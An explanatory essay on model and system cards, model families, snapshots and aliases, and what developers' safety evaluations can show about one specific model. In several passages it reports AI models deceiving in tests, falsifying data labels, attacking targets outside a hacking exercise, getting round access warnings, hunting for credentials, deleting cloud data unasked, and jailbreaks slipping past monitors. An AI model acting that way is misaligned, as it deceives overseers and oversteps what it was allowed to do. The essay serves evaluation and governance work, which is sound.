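# Model-family documentation and model-specific evaluation: what developers' documents can show about the safety of one AI model

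## What a model document describes: families, versions and deployed systems

A model card explains what an AI model is for, what went into its training and how it performed in tests. A system card does the same for a model together with the filters, instructions and other components around it. Developers, the companies that train models and usually sell access to them, publish these documents alongside new releases. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that regulators, researchers and businesses that build on the models increasingly use the published test results as evidence of how a system behaves.

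Most large developers sell their models in families, groups that share a name or a generation, and often write one document for the whole group. A hospital buying access or a regulator investigating a complaint deals with one version. How much they can learn about that version from good results for the family depends on exactly what the developer tested, and a model's name is usually not enough to identify that.

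### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card, a record of one or two pages that it proposed should accompany every released model. The card would cover the model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its results broken down by factors such as age, sex and skin type. The researchers, most of them at Google, were responding to a series of commercial face recognition and comment moderation systems that worked badly for particular groups of people. Users had discovered these faults after the systems were released.

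The template has a line near the top where whoever fills in the card should give the model's version and explain how it differs from earlier ones, so that readers can match known bugs to the right release. One of the two worked examples compares versions 1 and 5 of a toxicity classifier, a program that scores online comments for rudeness, on the same artificial test sentences. Version 1 did badly on sentences that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Version 5, which came after the developers had worked on the bias, gave much more even results. Both versions were called TOXICITY, so a card that left out the version number could have been right about one and badly wrong about the other. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each new release. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and wanted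 outside audits as well.

Tying a document to a version is not a new demand, since it was in the first template. Developers have used that template unevenly. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and less than a fifth of the existing cards had the section on risks, limitations and biases filled in. Google's current guide for readers, *Explore a model card*, explains entries on architecture, intended use, hardware, software and evaluation, but it does not include a version entry, though a card can carry the version in its title.

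System cards came a few years later. In February 2022, Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta argued in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* that when a product contains many models, separate model cards leave out how the parts fit together. Their main example was the ranking of posts in a feed, where several models, some ordinary software and sometimes human reviewers all contribute to the order a user sees. The group also foresaw that system cards would be hard to maintain, because engineers keep retraining and replacing the component models, and somebody then has to correct the card, largely by hand.

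OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took up the idea for its large language models. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) credits both kinds of card as inspiration and counts use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between a model and a system with a common comparison, in which the model is an engine that goes nowhere without the rest of the car.

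Developers now use these labels inconsistently. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Meta. Meta's 22 cards mostly explain feeds and search on Facebook and Instagram to ordinary users. Google puts similar safety material in model cards, and Microsoft puts it in Transparency Notes. A document's title is therefore a poor guide to whether it covers a bare model or a whole product, or one version or several. "Vendor document" is a convenient name for all of them, since the developer publishes each one.

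### One training run, several products

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The GPT-4 card describes two usual stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of internet text. The developer then trains it further on additional data, using human ratings of its answers, so that it produces output people prefer. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved state is a checkpoint.

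The second stage can change a model's behaviour a great deal. OpenAI's card compares two versions of GPT-4, an early one that could follow instructions and the one it launched, which had further training for helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reports that the launched version behaved much more safely in most cases. Capability improvements also increasingly come from this later training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert review.

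An invented family makes the consequences easier to follow. Suppose a developer pre-trains one large network and sells four models under the name Larch.

- Larch is the general assistant. Its later training taught it to refuse dangerous requests.
- Larch Pro has exactly the same weights as Larch, with a setting that gives it more computing time before it answers.
- Larch Lab comes from the same pre-training, but the developer left out many of the refusals in later training, because the customers are vetted biologists.
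- Larch Mini is a separate, much smaller network that learned partly by imitating Larch's answers, a technique known as distillation. It is cheap and fast.

Each of the four is a variant, meaning one member of the family. The four variants use three sets of weights, because Larch and Larch Pro share one. A document with "Larch" on its cover could be about any one of these sets, or all three.

Real families look much like this. OpenAI's public list, *Models*, includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, with input prices from $10 down to 10 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It also gives each model's knowledge cutoff, the date up to which the model has information about the world: April 30, 2026 for Astra and Sol, May 18 for Luna and June 1 for Terra. The cutoffs differ, so the four apparently did not all learn from the same data.

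Variants also change over time. Suppose the developer releases Larch in March as `larch-2026-03-10`, trains it further, and releases the result in June as `larch-2026-06-02`. Each is a snapshot, a fixed version whose identifier is meant to refer only to that version. Customers who don't want to track snapshots can request `larch-latest`, an alias that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. In April it refers to the March snapshot, and in July to the June one.

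Aliases and snapshots are easy to confuse. According to Anthropic's documentation, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic calls the belief that it is an alias a common misconception. Abraham and Bucknall seem to share that belief, since they give it as an example of an alias. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a "snapshot", although the name points to the company's latest model and is an alias in the sense used above.

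Even a snapshot is only part of what people use. Someone who opens the Larch chat app reaches a deployed system, which is the weights plus everything the developer has put around them. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. A filter may block some requests and answers. The model may have tools such as web search, and settings that limit how long it can compute. A component called a router may also send easy questions to the smaller Larch Mini and hard ones to Larch, so a user who believes she is talking to Larch is sometimes talking to Larch Mini. A business that connects its own software to Larch through the developer's programming interface, or API, may get the same weights with a different prompt and no filter.

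Abraham and Bucknall sort later changes by where in this stack they occur. Some alter the model itself, for example through more training or quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Others alter the system around it, such as a filter, a prompt or a routing rule. Abraham and Bucknall put differences between the chat app and the API in a further layer at the surface. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational without changing the model's name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists the change as a system prompt update.

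These distinctions matter for safety because safeguards, the measures against harmful use or behaviour, sit in several parts of a deployed system. Larch's refusals are in its weights, and its filter is outside them. Developers combine the two with monitoring after release so that one failure does less damage, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes as defence-in-depth. A tester who sends dangerous requests to the chat app measures the refusals and the filter together. If the tester sends the same requests through an API without the filter, the result is closer to a measure of the weights alone, so the two scores can differ widely even when both tests are done correctly.

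### Two distinctions that people run together

Who produced a piece of evidence and whether it is about a particular model are separate questions. Readers often mix them up by sorting evidence into developers' general claims and independent tests of a particular model.

Model documents and test results differ in which models they cover. A family-level document makes statements about a family or several variants without tying each result to one snapshot. A model-specific evaluation produces a result for one identified version under stated conditions. A proxy result falls between the two, because it is measured on one model and then used as evidence about a related one. For example, if a developer tests whether a model called Larch gives advice on making weapons and lets the score stand for Larch Mini as well, the score is a proxy result for Larch Mini.

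The other question is who ran the test. In a first-party evaluation the developer did. In an independent evaluation it was a body that the developer does not control. Nothing in either answer settles the other, and all four combinations occur:

| | First-party | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Family-level | The developer's card gives one refusal rate for "Larch models". | A consumer group tries several Larch models and publishes a single grade for "Larch". |
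| Model-specific | The developer publishes the refusal rate of `larch-2026-03-10`, with the test settings. | A university laboratory runs its own questions on `larch-2026-03-10` and prints the identifier beside the scores. |

People forget the top right and bottom left boxes, but both have real examples. The other worked example from Mitchell and colleagues is a program that detects smiles in photographs. The researchers built and tested it themselves, and the card ties the results to "v1", so the evidence is first-party and specific to one version. In the opposite case, the evidence is independent but not tied to one version. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research organisation, made a preliminary assessment of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. In the overview of its system card, OpenAI reports the conclusion, "probably not yet", for GPT-4 in general,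 although the card distinguishes an early version from the launched one. Independent work can be even less specific. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Abraham and Bucknall treat as the work most similar to their own study, assesses whole developers.

Readers have some reason to trust a result when an independent laboratory produced it, but they also need to know which model the laboratory tested. An outside laboratory's test of Larch is not a test of Larch Mini, however honest the laboratory is.

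### The inference in four steps

Suppose the hospital wants Larch Mini to answer patients' questions. Its purchasing officer reads the Larch system card, finds good safety results throughout, and concludes that Larch Mini is safe for the job. Her conclusion about this model follows from the developer's results for the family only if four further claims are true, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. If she were 90% sure of each, and the four were independent, she should be only about 66% sure that all of them are true. If any is false, the card leaves open whether Larch Mini is safe.

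1. The tests support the claim. What the developer measured, under the conditions in which it measured it, is good evidence for the kind of safety that the hospital has in mind.
2. The results apply to this model. Either the developer ran the tests on Larch Mini, or it ran them on a relative similar enough, in the respects that matter, for the results to carry over.
3. This model is the one served. The Larch Mini that the document concerns is the Larch Mini that answers the hospital's patients, with the same weights and with the same safeguards around them. Abraham and Bucknall's term for a link of this kind that outsiders can check, running from a published evaluation to the model behind an interface, is a chain of custody.
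4. The report is accurate and complete. The developer ran the tests as it describes them, gives the results correctly, and has left out nothing that would change a reader's judgement.

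## How developers document several models at once

The hospital's purchasing officer has to find out which models the developer tested before she can ask whether the family's results carry over to Larch Mini. Developers report their testing in five ways. They may give separate results for several variants in one card, or refer readers to an earlier card for whatever they haven't changed. They may state that one model's results stand for another's. They may also report tests on a checkpoint from shortly before the release, or test a model that customers already use.

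OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains all five, so a reader has to classify each of its results separately.

### One card for several variants

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a set of six models. In ChatGPT, a fast model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, reasoned at length about harder ones. Each had a smaller "mini" version. Software developers could also pay to use an even smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-nano. The sixth, gpt-5-thinking-pro, was gpt-5-thinking with a setting that runs extra computation in parallel before it answers.

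OpenAI says in the introduction that the card focuses on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. An appendix gives results for the two minis and nano on four tests: two sets of requests for forbidden content, a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and a set of requests that combine text with images. Other results for the smaller models are scattered through the main text. The table below shows which models have results on selected tests. It leaves out Pro, which OpenAI handled differently.

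| Test | thinking | thinking-mini | thinking-nano | main | main-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content, jailbreaks, image requests | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Safe answers to requests about biological weapons | yes | yes | – | – | – |
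| Attacks on a simulated computer network | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Deception about its own work | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Outside assessments by METR and Apollo Research | yes | – | – | – | – |

The GPT-5 system card contains the least evidence about gpt-5-main-mini. ChatGPT switches to the mini models once a user reaches a usage limit, so someone who asks many questions may end up using it.

A smaller model can score much worse than a larger one on one measure and better on another. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 40%. The figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini were 22% and 26%, apparently because it declined to answer about half the questions. A hospital might care more about the lower rate of false answers than about the lower accuracy, and could not have guessed either from the gpt-5-thinking results.

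The network attack results were more surprising because the smaller model did better than the larger one. OpenAI gave each model five scenarios, with 30 attempts at each. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of them, while gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario in two attempts. With hints, the mini model also became the first to break into a simulated online shop, a harder scenario. Readers who saw only the larger model's results would have underestimated the smaller one. OpenAI attributes the larger model's weaker performance to its typically shorter solutions.

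From its tests on these two models, the company concludes that the "gpt-5 model series", which also includes nano and both main models, does not reach its threshold for high cyber risk. This may well be right, since even the mini model's successes fell far short of the threshold. But the conclusion rests on results for only two members of the family, and results on the same test had just shown that a smaller model is not necessarily less capable.

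OpenAI also states which models its safeguards cover. It says an automated monitor checks all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-pro and gpt-5-thinking-mini for dangerous biology, but the description does not mention nano. A business that builds on nano therefore cannot assume from the card that the monitor covers its users' conversations.

### Updates that rely on an earlier card

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduces GPT-5.2 as the latest model family in the GPT-5 series, with an Instant and a Thinking model. The introduction describes the approach to safety mitigations as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

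That sentence describes what the developer did to make the models safe, which doesn't establish that they are about equally safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares several generations on deliberately difficult conversations and gives the share of replies that stayed within the company's policies. Between GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, that share rose from 0.706 to 0.810 for harassment and from 0.808 to 0.927 for hate. OpenAI took largely the same approach to safety with these two neighbouring releases, yet their scores differed by more than ten percentage points on both measures. In this case, a reader who applied the older model's scores to the newer one would have underestimated how often it stayed within policy.

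References to earlier cards can also form a chain. GPT-5's monitor for dangerous biology came from ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product that can act on a user's behalf. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether the answer is safe to show. OpenAI did not test these components again for GPT-5, because they were the same models, and reprinted the older results. On a hard set of examples, the second stage caught about 84% of the content it should have caught. A reader who wants to know how well GPT-5.2's biology safeguards work may have to go back through the GPT-5 card to the ChatGPT agent card, and then find out whether "largely the same" includes this monitor.

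Reusing the results was reasonable for the monitor itself, but the monitor now had to read answers from a different model. OpenAI had some new evidence on this because it also paid people to attack gpt-5-thinking. Nineteen testers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks through the API and reported 46. Three of these produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a biological weapon, and it says the monitor would have blocked all three. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the card.

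Developers also edit cards after publication. On April 24, 2026, more than eight months after publishing the GPT-5 card, OpenAI added a section on whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. The same day, it added information about API safeguards to the GPT-5.5 card, published the day before. A purchasing officer who files "the GPT-5 card" as evidence should record the date of her copy.

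### Declared proxies

OpenAI disclosed that it did not rerun its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, except those for biology. Pro has the same weights as gpt-5-thinking, so the company judged that gpt-5-thinking's safety results were "strong proxies" for Pro's. It tested biological capability separately because Pro uses extra computation, which can raise a model's score on some tests. gpt-5-thinking was already close to the level of biological capability at which OpenAI requires its strongest safeguards, so a small improvement could have mattered.

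The arrangement was still in place in April 2026. OpenAI writes that it "generally" treats GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and that it tests Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risks or the appropriate safeguards. This is a little more informative than the GPT-5 version because it gives a general rule for exceptions. OpenAI still decides when extra computation is likely to matter, and a card's wording can't show whether it decides well, since that depends on how related models behave.

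With a declared proxy, the officer at least knows which model the developer tested, which one it did not test, and why it thought the difference unimportant. If the hospital plans to use Pro for something that long computation might affect, she can ask for a separate test. A sentence about "the series" is much harder for her to assess, because she has to work out for herself that some members have no test results.

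The company made a less obvious substitution in the same card. It used recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4 Thinking to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would break the content rules in ordinary use. It removed the last reply from each conversation, had GPT-5.5 write a new one, and used an automated system to label the new replies. From these labels, it estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy.

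The users in those conversations were reacting to the older model, and they might have written something different to the new one. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. It also says the figure covers only the model, and it expects a lower rate in the finished product, where other safeguards catch some of the replies. The card includes all of these caveats, but a reader who copies only the 0.056% figure into a spreadsheet will lose them.

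### Checkpoints from before the release

Outside testers need time, and developers often keep training the model while the testers work. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, spent three weeks testing gpt-5-thinking. If a developer wants such findings before launch, some tests may have to use a version slightly different from the one it releases.

The GPT-5 card describes several tests that were run at least partly on earlier versions of the model. OpenAI used a "near-final version" of gpt-5-thinking to check for deception in a large set of realistic conversations, and its monitor flagged about 2.1% of replies, compared with 4.8% for the older model o3. Microsoft's testers worked on several checkpoints over several weeks and gave one overall judgement about gpt-5-thinking. A minority of the testing in one biological weapons campaign used earlier checkpoints.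 Results from SecureBio, an outside group that tests models on dangerous biology, are labelled "July 13" and "July 26". If those are the dates of the versions SecureBio received, the versions were 25 and 12 days old when GPT-5 came out on August 7.

It is hard to say how much this matters, because readers can't tell from "near-final" what the developer changed afterwards. The late changes may be small formatting fixes, or they may include more training on when to refuse. In OpenAI's own comparison, the early and launched versions of GPT-4 behaved very differently, though that early version was much less finished than these near-final versions. A developer could remove most of the doubt by listing the late changes and repeating a few of the tests on the final version.

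Developers have good reason to test even earlier. METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because the risks it was looking for can arise before a public launch, when a company uses the model internally or somebody steals the weights. Early tests are more useful for preventing such harm but describe less exactly what customers eventually get, so a developer that cares about both has to test twice.

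Some results concern a version that the developer never intended to sell. OpenAI made a "helpful-only" version of gpt-5-thinking, without the usual training to refuse. This version was needed because the ordinary model refused every one of SecureBio's long biology tasks. Those refusals show that the training worked on those prompts, but not how much the model knows. The helpful-only version answered, so SecureBio could measure its ability.

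These results can mislead readers who overlook the label. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put both versions in situations designed to elicit it. The ordinary gpt-5-thinking acted deceptively in about 4% of cases and the helpful-only version in 28%. The GPT-5 System Card reports both rates, but only the lower one is for a model that the public could use.

### Tests on models already in use

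A developer can also test models it has already released. Ideally, it would print each snapshot's identifier beside its score so that customers could match the result to the version they request.

The GPT-5 card comes closest to this in its columns for older models. When OpenAI compares GPT-5 with o3 and GPT-4o, it uses the latest versions of those models and warns that the results may differ slightly from those it published when the models were released. A customer still using o3 in August 2025 could find more recent evidence about it in the GPT-5 card than in o3's own card. But the customer could not tell exactly which version of o3 OpenAI had tested, because "latest version", like `larch-latest`, may refer to a different model later.

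In early trials with real traffic, the company also found that sycophantic answers were less common with gpt-5-main than with the most recent GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Testers also attacked the finished product inside ChatGPT. Such results are about the deployed system, or something close to it. But the card refers to the new models by names such as gpt-5-thinking, and matching these names to the API identifiers is a separate problem. One of the most exact labels in the card is `o3-helpful-only-2025-04-03`, for a version without the normal refusals.

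A missing model identifier makes it harder to compare two cards. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 46.2% for gpt-5-thinking on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations about health. The GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 lists "GPT-5" at 41.6, or 34.7 after a new correction for long answers. OpenAI says it changed how it runs the test and recalculated the older scores, which may account for the entire drop from 46.2 to 41.6. Readers can't confirm this because "GPT-5" could mean more than one model, and OpenAI could have updated any of them in the meantime.

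### Releases without a card

Suppose instead that the developer published no safety document for Larch Mini, only a short announcement and a price. The hospital's list of approved models has a column for each model's safety document. The purchasing officer doesn't want to leave the cell empty, so she enters the card for Larch, the most closely related model she can find.

She has now declared a proxy on the developer's behalf. OpenAI let gpt-5-thinking stand in for Pro because their weights were identical. Larch Mini is a separate network, so the officer has no comparable reason. The next person to open the list will see a filled cell and may assume that the developer tested Larch Mini. It would be better to write "none found" in that column and put the Larch card in a separate column headed "related models".

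Public registers may not help a reader find information about a single model. Since 2023, developers in China have had to file AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. Qian examined more than 6,000 of these filings in *China's AI Landscape* and found that they mostly record model families. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share one entry under "DeepSeek", and most later updates do not appear in the register.

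### How many releases have results of their own

In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of those had the result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 models.

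That leaves 13 releases in neither group, though their developers may have published general assurances. SemiAnalysis did not count it as a result when a company said that it had trained a model for safety or had evaluated it. DeepSeek, for example, mentions safety evaluations and simulated attacks in its general account of how its models work, but a reader can't connect these to a score for any one version.

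Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a news report in Arabic, describes the method in more detail. The researchers read model cards, release notes and technical reports, looking for a number or a substantive finding on matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. They did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. Of the 857 models, 741 were meant for products and 116 for research.

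The decision not to extend results greatly affects the percentage. A company that releases one model in eight sizes on the same day and publishes thorough tests of the largest gets credit for one release out of eight, while a rival that sells a single size and publishes one weak test scores 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name and divide their versions differently. It also stressed that finding no result does not prove that nobody ran a test.

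The strict rule is right for the hospital, though, because the officer wants to know whether there is a published result for the model on her list. For these nine companies, the answer would be yes an estimated 3.6% of the time. This figure is weak evidence of how carefully the companies test in private.

The rule is also less demanding than it sounds, because one result is enough. All six GPT-5 models would probably get credit, since five have scores on forbidden content and Pro has separate biology tests. But gpt-5-main-mini would count as much as gpt-5-thinking, which has a far longer list of tests. This one launch does not provide an American percentage to compare with the Chinese one. The Indian Express notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for US developers, and a fair comparison would have to include all their releases, even the small and forgotten ones.

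A survey from earlier in the year seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models whose weights anyone can download. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety.

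Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words from a list of risks drawn up by NIST, the American standards institute. They found terms related to information security in 288 cards, and terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256. A card can include such a word without describing any test, so the search does not show that three quarters of popular open models have published safety results. The safety sections often consisted of general warnings that a model might produce harmful content, with nothing on how anyone had tested it or which attacks made it fail.

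A warning of this kind would count in a card's favor in the Hugging Face survey but not in the Chinese count. Conversely, a good test result in a separate technical report counts for SemiAnalysis but would not show up in a search of model cards. The two studies also chose their models differently. SemiAnalysis tried to cover everything that nine companies had released over more than five years, including research models that few people may have used. The Hugging Face survey covered the most downloaded models on one day in January 2026, regardless of developer. The gap between 75.2% and 3.6% therefore can't be read as the share of developers who talk about safety without testing for it.

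Among the 500 models, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's number of downloads and the number of governance-related terms in its card. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. So the officer can't assume that a widely used model has a detailed card.

The survey also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way when a model learned from another model's output. This complicates the idea of a closest relative. A small model may carry one company's name but have picked up much of its behaviour, including which requests it refuses, from another company's model, so the officer might choose the wrong card by going by name.

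### Why developers write for the family

Developers have good reasons to write about several models at once, even though these difficulties may seem to be a reason to give every model its own card.

Models documented together often share much of their training. OpenAI trained all six GPT-5 models with a method it calls safe-completions, which teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of either complying or refusing outright. One explanation of the method therefore covers all six models. If OpenAI had repeated it in six separate cards, it would have to make every correction six times and would eventually miss one. The group at Meta that proposed system cards was already worried about the work of keeping them up to date.

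The pace of releases also makes it hard to test every model separately. The 857 releases in the Chinese count work out to about three a week, and the most informative tests are slow. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5, mainly gpt-5-thinking. The same effort for each of the six models would take more than 30,000 hours. A developer that had to do this before every release would publish its results later, release fewer small models, or quietly weaken the tests.

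Roughly speaking, OpenAI instead ran cheap automated tests on nearly all the variants and saved the expensive human tests for gpt-5-thinking. I think this division would be sensible if the flagship were always the most dangerous model in the family, but the network attacks show that it sometimes isn't.

Developers can get all of these benefits and still name the model behind each result. For example, the SimpleQA table in the GPT-5 card has a separate column for each of seven models, four of them from the GPT-5 family.

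## Which safety claims a document can support

Suppose the developer does name the model behind each result, and the Larch card has a separate column for Larch Mini. The purchasing officer now knows which model the developer tested, but she still has to work out what the results show, because "Larch Mini is safe" could mean at least six different things.

### Six claims of increasing strength

The developer may mean only that it followed a process, such as paying outsiders to attack the model before release. It may mean that a test gave a certain result, such as 297 refusals out of 300 dangerous requests. It may also make a stronger claim, that Larch Mini is safer than the model it replaces, that it lacks some dangerous ability, or that its safeguards will stop a certain kind of attacker. The hospital needs the strongest claim, that Larch Mini is safe for answering patients' questions.

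| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a typical card supplies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed a process | Records of who tested what, when and for how long | A description, sometimes with hours and the names of outside testers | Proof that a step never took place |
| A test gave this result | The type of question, number of trials, settings and scoring method | A score and a short description, sometimes without the number of trials | A repeat of the same test on the same model with a clearly different score |
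| The model is safer than its predecessor | The same tests on both models, with enough trials to rule out chance | Scores side by side, mostly from the developer's own tests | A fair comparison in which the new model does worse on a harm that matters |
| It lacks a dangerous capability | Determined attempts to bring the capability out, with good tools, ample time and no refusals in the way | Scores below a threshold that the developer chose, and some expert testing | One verified success |
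| Its safeguards hold against a stated attacker | Attacks on the finished system by people with that attacker's skill, access and time | Results against known attacks and summaries of expert attacks | A successful attack within the stated limits |
| It is safe to deploy for a given use | Failure rates and consequences in that use, and an agreed level of acceptable risk | General results and the developer's judgement that release was acceptable | More harm than the agreed level, in a trial or in service |

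The claims near the top of the table can be true even if the model is dangerous. A developer might follow an excellent process, find that the model helps people make weapons, and report this accurately.

Some developers' documents support more of the claims in the table than others' do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared what eight developers had disclosed about dangerous-capability tests by late 2025. It listed tests of automated AI research for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but found no mention of such tests by the other five. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 would help attackers with chemical or biological weapons, but the institute found no account of their methods or scope. A reader can therefore conclude that Meta followed a process, but can't tell what the tests found.

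The longest cards contain much more. The Claude Opus 4.6 card (Anthropic, 2026) lists tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, sabotage and dangerous capabilities. Readers of such a card have plenty of results, but judging how much each one proves is harder than finding them.

### What clean trials show

Suppose the developer sends 300 dangerous requests to Larch Mini and it refuses all of them. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, since a model that fails on one in a thousand such requests will usually refuse all 300.

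If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. If Larch Mini failed 1% of the time, the developer would see 300 clean trials only about 5% of the time, so it can reasonably claim a rate "below 1%".

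At a million requests a day, that leaves room for a lot of failures:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The last column assumes that every request is like the ones in the test. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, 300 trials without a failure are still consistent with up to about ten failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

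Some developers now run enough trials to make the upper bound much lower. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had Astra redo the last turn in 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, as GPT-5.5 had done with users' conversations. An automated monitor then graded any misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour that goes against what users or developers want) from 0 to 4. No task received a 4, the grade for actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan, so the upper bound for that grade is about one in 18,000 tasks.

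That bound applies to what the monitor flags. If the monitor missed half of such behaviour, the bound on the behaviour itself would double, to about one in 9,000. The bound also applies to engineering work inside OpenAI, and the company treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use.

A small change in a prompt can affect a test result more than thousands of extra trials. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and checked whether the model attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled the internet out more explicitly.

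Apollo Research found a similar effect in a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). It falsified none in another 20,000 runs, where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Those 20,000 runs give an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate with the explanation, but the rate without it was eleven times that bound. If Apollo had stopped after 300 of the runs without the explanation, it would have had about a 60% chance of finding no falsification.

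The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 requests are ten requests each reworded 30 times, Larch Mini may handle every version of a request the same way. In the worst case, the developer has effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its warnings that an absence of observed failures in a test does not establish reliability in other settings. One warning concerned a test in which two services were planted as a trap while Astra worked on very hard hacking problems. Astra never fell for the trap, but OpenAI called the result limited evidence about other tasks because the test used only two planted services.

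### Safer than the last model

A test with some flaws, such as unrealistic questions, can still support a comparison between two models because both face the same questions. In the coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times at grade 3 or above and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Grade 3 includes actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The claim that Astra did better on these tasks, as judged by this monitor, is well supported.

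But a model can improve overall and still get worse in ways that matter to a customer. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, though almost all of the misalignment was low in severity. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment, but gave slightly more excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies, which might matter more to a hospital than to most other buyers.

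Results can also depend on whether errors are measured per claim or per answer. In conversations where users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per answer. The officer should give more weight to the 3% figure because patients read whole answers.

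Small differences between scores may mean nothing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The paper treats a system card as authoritative about the procedure a developer says it followed, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

Even a large, real improvement doesn't show that the new model is good enough. In another test, which was deliberately awkward and had mostly low stakes, the models ran into access warnings while doing office work. Sol looked for a way around the warnings in 64% of runs, and Astra still did so in 19%.

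### Which way a result errs

To show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer should make its tests err towards finding one. Suppose a developer gives dangerous biology questions to three checkpoints of Larch, one of which has no refusal training. They score 12%, 18% and 31%, and the developer reports only the 31%. If its threshold for concern is 50%, the reported score is a cautious basis for saying that the released model falls below that threshold.

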